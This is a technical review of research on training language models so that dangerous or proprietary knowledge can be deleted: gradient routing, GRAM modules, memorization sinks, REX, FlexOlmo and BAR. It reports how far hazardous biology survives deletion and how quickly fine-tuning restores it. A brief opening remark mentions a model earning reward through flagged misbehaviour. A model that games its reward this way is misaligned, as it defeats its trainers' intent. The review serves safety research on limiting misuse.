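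Ward and colleagues distinguish two effects that the original account of absorption combines. Unlabelled examples may cause smaller updates to all weights because the model already predicts them well. Or the updates may be as large as before but fall mostly on the reserved weights. In their exploratory runs, gradient sizes differed less between the reserved weights and the rest than they did in the bilingual model, and they call their evidence for the second effect weak. Some of their results may have a simpler cause. A model that already earns its reward through flagged misbehaviour gets little extra reward from trying other kinds, so it may never learn them.

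The practical advantage looks better established than the proposed explanation, absorption. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the advantage again in an 800-million-parameter model with several removable modules, even with half the labels missing. They too say that absorption needs direct investigation.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

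Separating biology from medicine is a harder test than separating Spanish from English, because the two subjects overlap much more. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to put each article in a single category, so an article on medicine could contain a lot of unlabelled biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. A tenth of the other articles formed the retain set.

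They compared the result with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Since differences in loss are hard to interpret, they converted each loss into the training compute that an ordinary model would need to reach it. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 62% of the compute. The last column gives the amount of biology text needed in later fine-tuning to bring each model back to the biology loss of an unfiltered model.

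| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The filtered models do better on general knowledge because the freed compute was used to train them on more general text. Selective Gradient Masking slowed general learning by 5 or 6% (Shilov and colleagues give both figures), but it removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and damaged knowledge of medicine and chemistry much less than the strict filter did. The loss rose across biology tokens broadly, not just on a few extreme ones. A second run, with military topics in place of biology, gave a similar pattern.

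The relearning figures are the strongest part of the evidence. Shilov and colleagues also applied a common unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), to a finished model. RMU fine-tunes a model so that its internal vectors move towards a random direction when it processes texts it should forget. This model regained its biology knowledge after training on 13 million tokens, a seventh of what the model with deleted weights needed. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology.

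A model might relearn biology slowly just because it is worse at everything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched that of the model with deleted weights. The model with deleted weights then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at the start, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge had been only superficially removed.

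### Stronger rivals

Both filters in the Wikipedia test worked on whole articles, and filtering has improved since. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical knowledge by hiding individual medical tokens and keeping the text around them. In a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the remaining medical ability matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, it matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. A token-level filter could also remove the biology in a medical article, which the weak filter had to let through.

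Rathi and Radford confirmed that wrong labels do harm by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They found that setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious is a partial remedy. This removes most of the medical text, and a large enough model can still learn other subjects from the remaining data, though it performs somewhat worse on them. This weakens the case for reserved weights, since a developer with a mediocre classifier and plenty of compute can filter aggressively instead.

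Resistance to relearning doesn't require localization either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and, once every 50 training steps, took a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the medical loss of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering. Neither of these papers compares its method with Selective Gradient Masking.

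These token counts are far smaller than the 85 million in the Wikipedia test, but the models, texts and targets differ, and Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate for each model. Relearning figures are therefore only comparable within a single study, and "92 million tokens" isn't a general measure of how safe a deletion is.

With reserved weights, the developer can in principle get both a full model and one without the capability from the same training run. Filtering and suppression produce only the model without the capability, and leave no separate part that the developer could put back.

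### Containment, exclusivity and overlapping subjects

The Wikipedia model does well on relearning speed, the stricter test of containment. It took about as long to learn biology as models that had never read the biology articles. But a capability is easier to delete cleanly if the model barely had it, and this model already had a penalty of 85% on biology before the deletion. Only a few dozen neurons and one head per layer could learn the subject, and they didn't learn it well.

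Shilov and colleagues then relaxed the restrictions. They reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology texts update the word vectors and the second MLP matrices throughout the model. The penalty on biology before deletion fell to 30%, but after deletion it was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering. So the model learned more biology, and more of it was stored outside the reserved weights. The bilingual test also let both languages update the word vectors, so whatever training had stored in the vectors for Spanish words remained after the deletion.

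Exclusivity is harder to judge from these results. The penalty is small on general knowledge (5%) but large on neighbouring subjects (38%). Some of the larger penalty would occur under any method, since articles about cells also teach a model some medicine. The 7% penalty from the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, gives an idea of how much. Much of the rest probably comes from absorption. Unlabelled articles on medicine resemble biology, so they also tend to train the reserved weights, and deleting those weights removes the medical knowledge stored there. Ward and colleagues describe the same failure in their experiments, where the weights they deleted may have contained skills the model needed.

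Labelling more medical articles as retain texts would help with this. Only a tenth of the non-biology articles ran with the reserved weights switched off, and more labels would train the network to process medical text without those weights. But the rest of the network would also learn any biology in those articles, with no absorption to limit it. An article on antibiotics can be labelled as biology, labelled as a retain text, or left unlabelled, and each choice sacrifices either some medical knowledge or some containment of biology.

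Some subjects overlap so much that labels can't separate them. Before trying routing, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and redraw handwritten digits from 0 to 4. Its compressed code could also be used to redraw 5 to 9, which the network had never seen. Leaving those digits out of the data had not kept the ability out of the network, because all ten digits share strokes and loops. Routing the two groups of digits to separate halves of the code, with an added penalty that pushed the code's entries towards zero, did separate the abilities, but each half then had to learn its own strokes and loops. Separating biology from medicine in this way would mean learning cell biology twice, once in the weights to be kept and once in the weights to be removed. The copy that is kept would be part of what the developer wanted to remove.

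## Adding removable modules for several capabilities or data sources

Selective Gradient Masking gives a developer two models from one training run, one with biology knowledge and one without, but developers may need many more versions. A vaccine laboratory may need virology but no hacking techniques, a security firm may need the reverse, and the public version should perhaps have neither. Publishers may each want a different book removed, at different times. A developer could filter the data and train a separate model for every combination, but this would be far too expensive for the largest models. Training one model with many removable parts would be cheaper.

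### GRAM

Roland and colleagues built such a model with a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each layer has an ordinary MLP, the core, and beside it one small extra MLP for each specialist subject, usually about a tenth as wide. The layer adds up the outputs of the MLPs that are switched on:

output = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

E₁ is the core, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 when Eᵢ is on and 0 when it is off, and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ holds virology knowledge, a user whose only special access is to virology gets E₁(h) + E₂(h), and a user with no special access gets E₁(h). Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router. The text's label determines the modules' mᵢ values during training, and the developer sets them afterwards.

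The core includes the attention layers, word vectors and everything else that the subjects share. A batch of virology papers runs through the core and the virology module. The batch always updates the module, and it updates the core with probability p_as ("auxiliary spread"). A batch of general text runs through the core and always updates it. With probability p_cr ("core robustness"), the batch also runs through and updates a randomly chosen module.

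Containment is therefore incomplete by design. In the experiments with real specialist text, p_as was 0.5, so the shared weights learned from half of the virology batches.

### The compute ratio

A loss of 3 on virology papers and a loss of 3 on computer code mean different things. To compare them, Roland and colleagues convert each loss into training time. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about a hundred times along the way, and fit a curve to the results:

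L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the training step and A, s₀ and α are constants for that subject. Solving for s gives the step at which the ordinary model reaches a loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio of another model is s(ℓ) for that model's loss, divided by s(ℓ) for the ordinary model's final loss.

Suppose A = 10, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 3.98. A model with a loss of 4.27 is level with the ordinary model at about step 5,000, so its compute ratio is 0.5. A model with a loss of 5.01 is level with step 1,000 and has a ratio of 0.1. (The penalties in the Wikipedia experiment express much the same thing the other way round, so a penalty of 38% is a compute ratio of 0.62.)

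The fair comparison for a model with a subject removed is a model that never trained on that subject. Removal can't realistically reduce performance on the subject to zero, because a model that knows English and some science can already predict much of a paper on viruses.

Roland and colleagues used this measure to show how the two probabilities affect small models trained on children's stories. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the score on general text from 0.90 to 0.97 and the score on subjects the developer keeps from 0.88 to 1.04. It also raised the score on the removed subjects from 0.69 to 0.89, because more of what the model learned about them had gone into the core.

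The other probability, p_cr, affects how well the core works with and without a module. With p_cr at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general text with no module but 0.87 with one switched on, because the module had never been trained on general text and its output interfered. With p_cr at 1, the core came to depend on a module and scored only 0.79 without one. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 gave about 0.93 with or without a module.

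### Stories, specialist papers and larger models

The main test on stories used a 26-million-parameter model and two million stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own module, and the other 44 served as the general text. The table gives average compute ratios. "After retraining" means after brief fine-tuning on 128 passages from each removed topic.

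| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, five separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model plus LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure with a fifth of the training. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible on the forget set, lost nearly all of its effect after retraining. The adapter model seems to forget best, but it was also worse at general text. A low score on removed topics is little evidence of successful removal by itself. DEMix, which has no shared core, scored 0.26 on those topics because it had hardly learned anything.

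When Roland and colleagues raised the number of modules from four to twenty, scores on general text and kept topics barely changed. Scores on removed topics rose somewhat, ranging between 0.65 and 0.74. The total amount of specialist text stayed the same, so each module trained on less of it.

Topics in children's stories are easy to do without, so a more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The general text included scientific papers on other subjects in the same format, so that a module couldn't score well just by learning what a paper looks like. GRAM's results again roughly matched those of filtering, both on general text and on the kept and removed subjects. GRAM also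 resisted retraining on half a million tokens of a removed subject about as well as filtering did, whereas most of MaxEnt's effect disappeared.

A developer can also partly switch on a module by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number increased, performance on the module's subject improved smoothly to the level of the ordinary model, and performance on general text did not change.

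But LoRA adapters did just as well in this test, and they are simpler. The developer trains a model on filtered data, then fits one adapter per subject while the rest of the weights stay frozen. Containment is automatic because the frozen weights were never trained on the labelled specialist text. Roland and colleagues also swapped the two module types, using adapters in GRAM and small MLPs in the later fine-tuning. Neither change made much difference, so when and how the modules are trained seems to matter more than their form.

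Rathi and Radford favour a similar approach, in which the developer releases a filtered model to the public and trains the missing content back in for trusted users. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn material less well when it is introduced after pretraining, which would favour GRAM. The 800-million-parameter test showed no such disadvantage, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the test suited adapters because it used little specialist text and made only one pass through it.

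Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general language, which any text can teach, while larger ones also learn the subject itself, which requires the specialist text.

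The growing resistance to retraining is less impressive than it looks because the attacker always got about half a million tokens per subject, which is 22% of a subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The results for the two largest models also come from only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than the trend predicted, but Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients within a training step, not to scale.

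### Missing labels

These results assume that every text is correctly labelled. In another test, with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues deleted half of the labels. Filtering and adapters then have to treat all unlabelled text as general text, including virology papers. For unlabelled text, GRAM switches on every module and trains all the weights. After the modules were deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. On general text it was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

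Roland and colleagues attribute this result to absorption, which is the best argument for using GRAM instead of adapters. However, they deleted all four modules together. The test therefore shows that much of the specialist knowledge had collected outside the core, but not that knowledge from unlabelled virology data had gone into the virology module rather than the nuclear physics one. They say that the unrelated modules learned far less, but confirming this would require deleting the modules one at a time. The labels were also missing at random, and nobody has tested GRAM with the more systematic errors of a real classifier.

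### Combining modules

Four modules have 2⁴ = 16 on-off settings, and matching them all by filtering would take 16 training runs. The modules worked together even though training on labelled text never switched on more than one at a time. With all four on, GRAM predicted virology papers as well as with the virology module alone, whereas turning on all four LoRA adapters lowered performance in every category.

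Roland and colleagues have no firm explanation. One possibility is that each adapter learns its correction without any other adapter present, while p_cr means that GRAM's core is sometimes trained with modules unrelated to the text. They published results for this model in six of the sixteen settings.

An experiment with a different mechanism suggests that the other ten would need testing too. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) restricted 1.7-billion-parameter models by lowering the rank of selected MLP matrices, using separate sets of restrictions for hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When they combined two sets, the hazardous subjects mostly stayed suppressed, but restrictions that were harmless alone could damage fluency and other knowledge in combination.

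Restrictions that are harmless alone can cause errors together because their effects can add up. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 3 points, and each of two restrictions cuts that lead by 2. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, but not under both. The same could happen with GRAM, though its core is at least trained often with every module off. Testing every setting is feasible with four modules, but not with twenty, which have more than a million settings.

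### Why memorized text is hard to cut out

GRAM's modules correspond to subjects, but a copyright or privacy claim concerns a particular source, such as a book or web page. The aim is then a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that source.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) studied why it is difficult to remove memorized text from a finished model. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each, which the models memorized. In another version, the memorized passages were random token strings. They used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible and switch them off. The more careful method removed the random strings with little harm to the model, but it worked poorly on the memorized stories.

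A memorized story uses the same words and grammar as other stories. In a simplified linear network, Ghosal and colleagues prove that gradient descent stores such memories partly in features the network already uses for general purposes, even when separate features are available. Experiments that plant odd strings in the training data and then remove them from the model therefore overstate how easily memorized text can be removed.

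Gradient routing, the obvious remedy, failed. It reserved some neurons for the repeated stories and the rest for all other text, which made the model worse at language in general because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the reserved neurons made the model even worse, and the harm grew with longer training.

Suppose the right output for some ordinary text is 1, and the reserved neurons contribute 0.4. The other neurons learn to supply the remaining 0.6, so the output falls to 0.6 when the reserved neurons are deleted. Blocking gradients doesn't prevent this, because the reserved neurons still take part in the prediction. Selective Gradient Masking avoids the problem on retain texts by setting the reserved weights to zero, and GRAM runs much of its general text with every module off.

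Ghosal and colleagues' own method trains most neurons on every document. For each document, it also activates a fixed selection of the remaining neurons, called sinks. In the small experiments, 70% of the neurons were shared across all documents, and each document used 30% of the sinks.

Between repetitions of a story, training on thousands of other texts partly erases it from the shared neurons. The story's sinks are active for fewer of those texts, so they retain more of it. An effect much like absorption then keeps the story from building up in the shared neurons. After training, the developer switches off all the sinks.

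In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorized stories and new ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did, so they kept the benefit of having read the stories repeatedly. But up to half of the memorization may have remained in the shared neurons. The method also depends on recognizing repeated copies of a document. In a small model, it still worked when up to 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but it worked much less well when 50% were.

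### Removing one article among six million

Switching off all the sinks removes every memorized passage at once. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted the design to remove individual sources. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. An article's title served as the seed for a random number generator, which picked 100 of the sinks. To remove an article, the operator blocks its selection of sinks, and the model instead uses the selection for the most similar other article.

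Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions. For each one, they divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. The ratio fell sharply for facts the model could have learned only from the removed article. It hardly changed for facts that also appeared in other articles, or for facts a model could infer from them. A model retrained without the article gave about the same results on all three kinds. Two conventional unlearning methods damaged the model's knowledge of shared facts about as fast as its knowledge of the facts they were meant to remove.

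This is the right result for a copyright claim, but it may be wrong for a dangerous recipe or a private address, because a fact that appears on three pages remains after one of them is removed.

The design also stretches the idea of a module, because articles share neurons. Each sink serves about 6 million × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 articles, and each article has its own combination of sinks. Two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average. Blocking one combination leaves the others intact, but the weights stay in the model, and anyone who has them and the code for picking sinks could unblock the article.

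Ghosal and colleagues mention a permanent alternative, setting the article's sinks to zero. This would also zero an average of 1.25 of each other article's 100 sinks. If the sinks are selected at random, 80 such removals would zero about 63% of the pool. Large-scale removal is therefore practical only for a company that runs the model itself and can keep the blocked combinations out of use.

Larger sources are easier to handle. In another test, Ghosal and colleagues sorted web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and added the seven Harry Potter books as another source. With the books' sinks turned off, the model predicted text from the books no better than a model never trained on them, and it relearned the books no faster. NPO, one of the conventional methods, lost its effect within ten steps of retraining. The separation seems to do little harm to general ability, since a model of this design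 averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks and an ordinary one averaged 55.5%.

The developer has to choose the sources before training. If each module covers one article, the developer can remove a whole article but not a single paragraph of it.

### Moving knowledge into new experts

Most models already exist, and nobody trained them with removable parts. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move knowledge within a finished mixture-of-experts model. Their method, REX, works as follows:

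1. Count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and scale down the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the copies. General text updates only the original experts and runs without the copies. The router learns from both, with added penalties that steer hazardous text towards the copies and general text away from them.
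3. Delete the copies, and apply the unlearning method RMU to what remains.
4. Put the copies back, train the whole model to follow instructions, and delete them again before the public release.

The table shows the results of the steps in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. The test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and guessing scores 25%.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio |
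|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| After moving and deleting, without RMU | 62.9% |
| After the same RMU step alone | 41.6% |
| After both | 32.4% |
| After both, with the copies put back | 80.8% |

Putting the copies back restores nearly all of the model's earlier knowledge, so the copies can supply that knowledge. But it isn't confined to them, because deleting them removes only about a third of the original score above chance, and RMU has to suppress much of the rest. Deletion still has an effect that RMU can't achieve alone. In a similar model, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts instead of the copies had almost no effect on the score.

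Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of instructions that excluded the life sciences. For a model treated only with RMU, and tuned separately for the comparison, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. They kept the REX model's copies in place during fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards, and its score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%.

That is a good result for a developer's own fine-tuning, but it is less informative about what happens after release, because a person who downloads the public model has no copies to put back. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model without the copies, the score rose to 63.0%. Most of the hazardous knowledge came back without any training on biology, so it must have survived in the remaining weights.

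### Overlap, later training and practical use

Deletion also removed some harmless knowledge. The REX model's score on the general test MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues treated for biology, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in score. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the GRAM research, acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

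Part of the difficulty is that a label applies to a whole text. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead split each training example for image generators. A caption such as "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle", which goes to a removable branch of the attention layers, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to a shared branch. The model can then learn about light and sand from the picture and still lose what it learned about the rifle when the developer detaches the removable branch.

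They tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, treating the dogs as permitted content and the other 869 classes as stand-ins for unsafe content. A generator trained on everything produced a recognizable forbidden object for 67% of the prompts that asked for one, while the version with its branch detached produced none. That version's pictures of permitted content were also better than those of a model trained on permitted images alone, scoring 8.35 against 10.72 on a standard measure where lower is better. Captions make it easy to separate the rifle from the sand, but a paragraph on how a virus enters a cell is harder to split because the same sentences can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker.

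Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether training a GRAM model to follow instructions or behave well would strengthen or weaken the separation. The REX results are mildly encouraging, but REX has a router that sends hazardous text to the right experts, whereas a developer using GRAM would have to label the new training data or treat it as unlabelled. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for their Wikipedia model.

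No product uses GRAM. It has not been applied to any Claude model, and Anthropic, which supported the research, says "we're not sure it ever will be". The evaluations measured how well models predict text, not what they can do with their knowledge. Roland and colleagues expect adding GRAM to a production system to take considerable engineering work, which developers may prefer to avoid.

### Relearning and working out what was removed

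A capable model might make up for a missing module. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether it would stay useful once models can keep learning and work out any missing knowledge themselves. In a simpler version of the problem, which already exists, a user puts dangerous information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their model to be as vulnerable to this as a filtered model.

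The reply on LessWrong was that the question applies equally to data filtering, and that both methods remain useful. A user who gives a model huge amounts of virology text has to put it in the prompt, where the developer of a closed model can notice it and intervene. The model also needs more computation to work out the missing knowledge from millions of tokens of background than to use knowledge it already has.

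This is a convincing defence of GRAM against filtering, but a weaker defence of removal in general. Monitoring is one of the imperfect safeguards that removal was supposed to back up, and a developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers. The extra computation is an obstacle, but it shrinks as models reason better and computation becomes cheaper.

Roland and colleagues note that, in the scaling results, larger models fall further behind an unrestricted model of the same size on the removed subjects but are still better at those subjects than smaller models are. The compute ratio for virology could therefore keep falling with each generation of models while the public version gets steadily better at virology.

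## Training experts separately and replacing them one at a time

All the modules in a GRAM model come from a single training run. Software teams, by contrast, can write the parts of a program at different times and replace one part when they have a better version. Several groups have tried to build language models this way, with whole MLPs as the parts. The layers of a mixture of experts already contain separate sub-networks, but ordinary training rarely gives an expert the kind of content that a maintainer would want to replace.

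### How a router chooses experts

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer is a matrix with one row for each expert. It multiplies the token's running vector h by this matrix, converts the resulting scores into probabilities pᵢ, and runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities:

output = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

Every token gets its own selection of experts in every layer. A layer might have 128 experts and run eight of them per token, so a page of text can easily use them all.

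Without any correction, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the others learn very little. Developers prevent this with a load-balancing penalty such as

L_balance = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and one active per token, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1 if the router uses them evenly, and 4 if it always picks the same one with certainty. Nothing in this procedure refers to the subject of a text.

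### What experts specialize in

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether experts match subjects anyway. In two open models, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 topics. If an expert handled one subject, all 20 of its features would belong to one topic. On average, each expert's features covered about 11 topics, compared with 16.6 for a random assignment, so the experts were somewhat more coherent than chance but far from handling a single subject.

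Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is superposition. Features that are rarely active together can share an expert without much interference, which favours combining unrelated subjects. The second is load balancing. If developers compute the load-balancing penalty over a small batch of mostly medical text, it spreads the medical tokens across all the experts.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used a language model to label hundreds of experts and concluded that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. The two papers disagree about whether an expert typically performs one task or many, but neither found an expert that specializes in a subject such as biology.

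The experts a model uses to read a question may also differ from those it uses to answer it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found that prompts with different meanings could activate nearly the same experts while the model read them, but different experts once it began to write. An engineer who records which experts are active while the model reads biology questions may therefore miss the ones that matter for the answers.

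### DEMix: one expert per source

One remedy is to assign each expert to a data source by hand. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and gave each source its own MLP in every layer. During training, the source's label replaces the router, so every token of a court opinion goes through the legal expert. For text of unknown origin, the model estimates how well each source matches it and mixes the experts accordingly.

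With equal training time, the smallest DEMix model had a perplexity of 17.8, compared with 20.6 for an ordinary model. At the largest size the difference was smaller, with DEMix at 13.4 and the ordinary model at 13.8. An ordinary model that trained on equal amounts of each source, with a label at the start of each text, also reached 13.4. The largest DEMix model had 7 billion parameters and the ordinary model had 1.3 billion, so at that size maintenance is a stronger reason than accuracy to use separate experts.

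A developer can add a DEMix expert for a new source, or delete one to restrict access. But the attention layers were trained on all eight sources, so deleting the legal expert leaves behind whatever those layers learned from court opinions.

### FlexOlmo: experts trained on private data

FlexOlmo closes that gap by freezing the shared layers before anyone trains on private data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organizations such as hospitals and publishers that might contribute to a model but cannot hand over their data. It works as follows:

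1. A central developer trains an ordinary model on public web text and gives every data owner a copy. In the main experiment, this model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's MLPs, so that every layer has a public expert and a private one that start out identical. The owner then trains the private expert, along with its row of the router, on 50 billion tokens of private data. Everything else stays frozen.
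3. The developer places all the private experts beside the public one and stacks their router rows into a single matrix.
4. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router row. No retraining is necessary.

Training each private expert beside the frozen public one teaches it to work with a fixed partner, and so indirectly with the other private experts. In a test with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 across a set of benchmarks, while a version without this step averaged 38.8.

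Nobody can train the router on everyone's data, so each private expert's row in the router starts as the average of vectors that summarize documents from the owner's collection. Training then adjusts that row only against the public row, so the news and math rows are not compared until the merge. To compensate, Shi and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from each private expert's score. With a deduction of 0.5, a news expert that scores 2.3 drops to 1.8 and ranks below a public expert that scores 2.0. The developer can also tune the router afterwards on public texts that resemble the private ones.

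The full model had seven private experts, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, math and Reddit. The researchers had all the data for these experts and used it to stand in for private data. The full model averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The experts were poor models by themselves, and the code expert averaged only 30.7.

When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. This is the desired pattern, but the drop on the news benchmark could not have been large, because the public model scored 76.0 on news writing without any private expert and the full model scored 80.7.

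A stronger reason to trust the deletion is that none of the remaining experts or attention layers trained on the news collection, although the optional router tuning uses public texts chosen because they resemble it. Specialist data is therefore much better contained than in GRAM, whose core learned from half of the specialist batches. As with the removable Wikipedia articles, deletion does not remove facts that also appear in the remaining data.

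An expert can leak its training data until it is deleted. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 math documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. They extracted 0.1% of the documents from the public model, 0.7% from FlexOlmo and 1.6% from a model trained entirely on the math data. Even 0.7% might be too high for an owner of medical records, and they recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

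### BAR: replacing one expert in a finished assistant

FlexOlmo covers pretraining, but a useful assistant also needs post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions, call tools and refuse harmful requests. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that FlexOlmo's frozen layers prevent much of this. A math expert made no progress in reinforcement learning. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with frozen word vectors and 46.4 with trainable ones, because calling tools involves new special tokens. In announcing the method, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) said that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which MLPs can hold, while post-training changes behaviour that also depends on the shared layers.

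Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a finished 7-billion-parameter assistant and gives each new expert its own copy of the shared layers, which it unfreezes in stages:

- In mid-training, which is further pretraining on a large collection of texts from one domain, only the expert learns.
- In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, the word vectors and the unembedding matrix learn too.
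- In reinforcement learning, where a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones, all the shared layers learn, including attention.

The math and code experts went through all three stages, while the tool-use and safety experts had only supervised fine-tuning. Each expert needed general examples in its fine-tuning data. The math expert's chat score was 40.9 with them and 15.7 without them.

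Morrison and colleagues combine the experts by putting them beside a frozen "anchor" expert, which holds the original assistant's MLPs, and averaging the copies of the shared layers. They then train only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data.

They tested replacement twice, keeping the other experts fixed. In one test, they replaced a code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, which raised the combined model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9. In the other, they added reinforcement learning to a math expert that had completed only the earlier training stages, and the math score rose from 43.2 to 56.2. The table shows the change in every domain, in points out of 100.

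| Domain | New code expert | Math expert with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +16.5 | +0.3 |
| Math | −0.4 | +13.0 |
| Tool use | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Safety | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| Chat | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Knowledge | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Reasoning | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Both upgrades produced large gains in their target domains, and no other domain lost more than half a point. This is good evidence of exclusivity at the level of whole skills. It is also a little surprising, because the change isn't confined to the new expert. Reinforcement learning alters the math copy's attention layers, which are then averaged into the attention layers that all the experts share.

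The next table compares BAR with other ways to add the same four domains. "Overall" also includes knowledge and reasoning, which varied less.

| Method | Overall | Chat | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Continued training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
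| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

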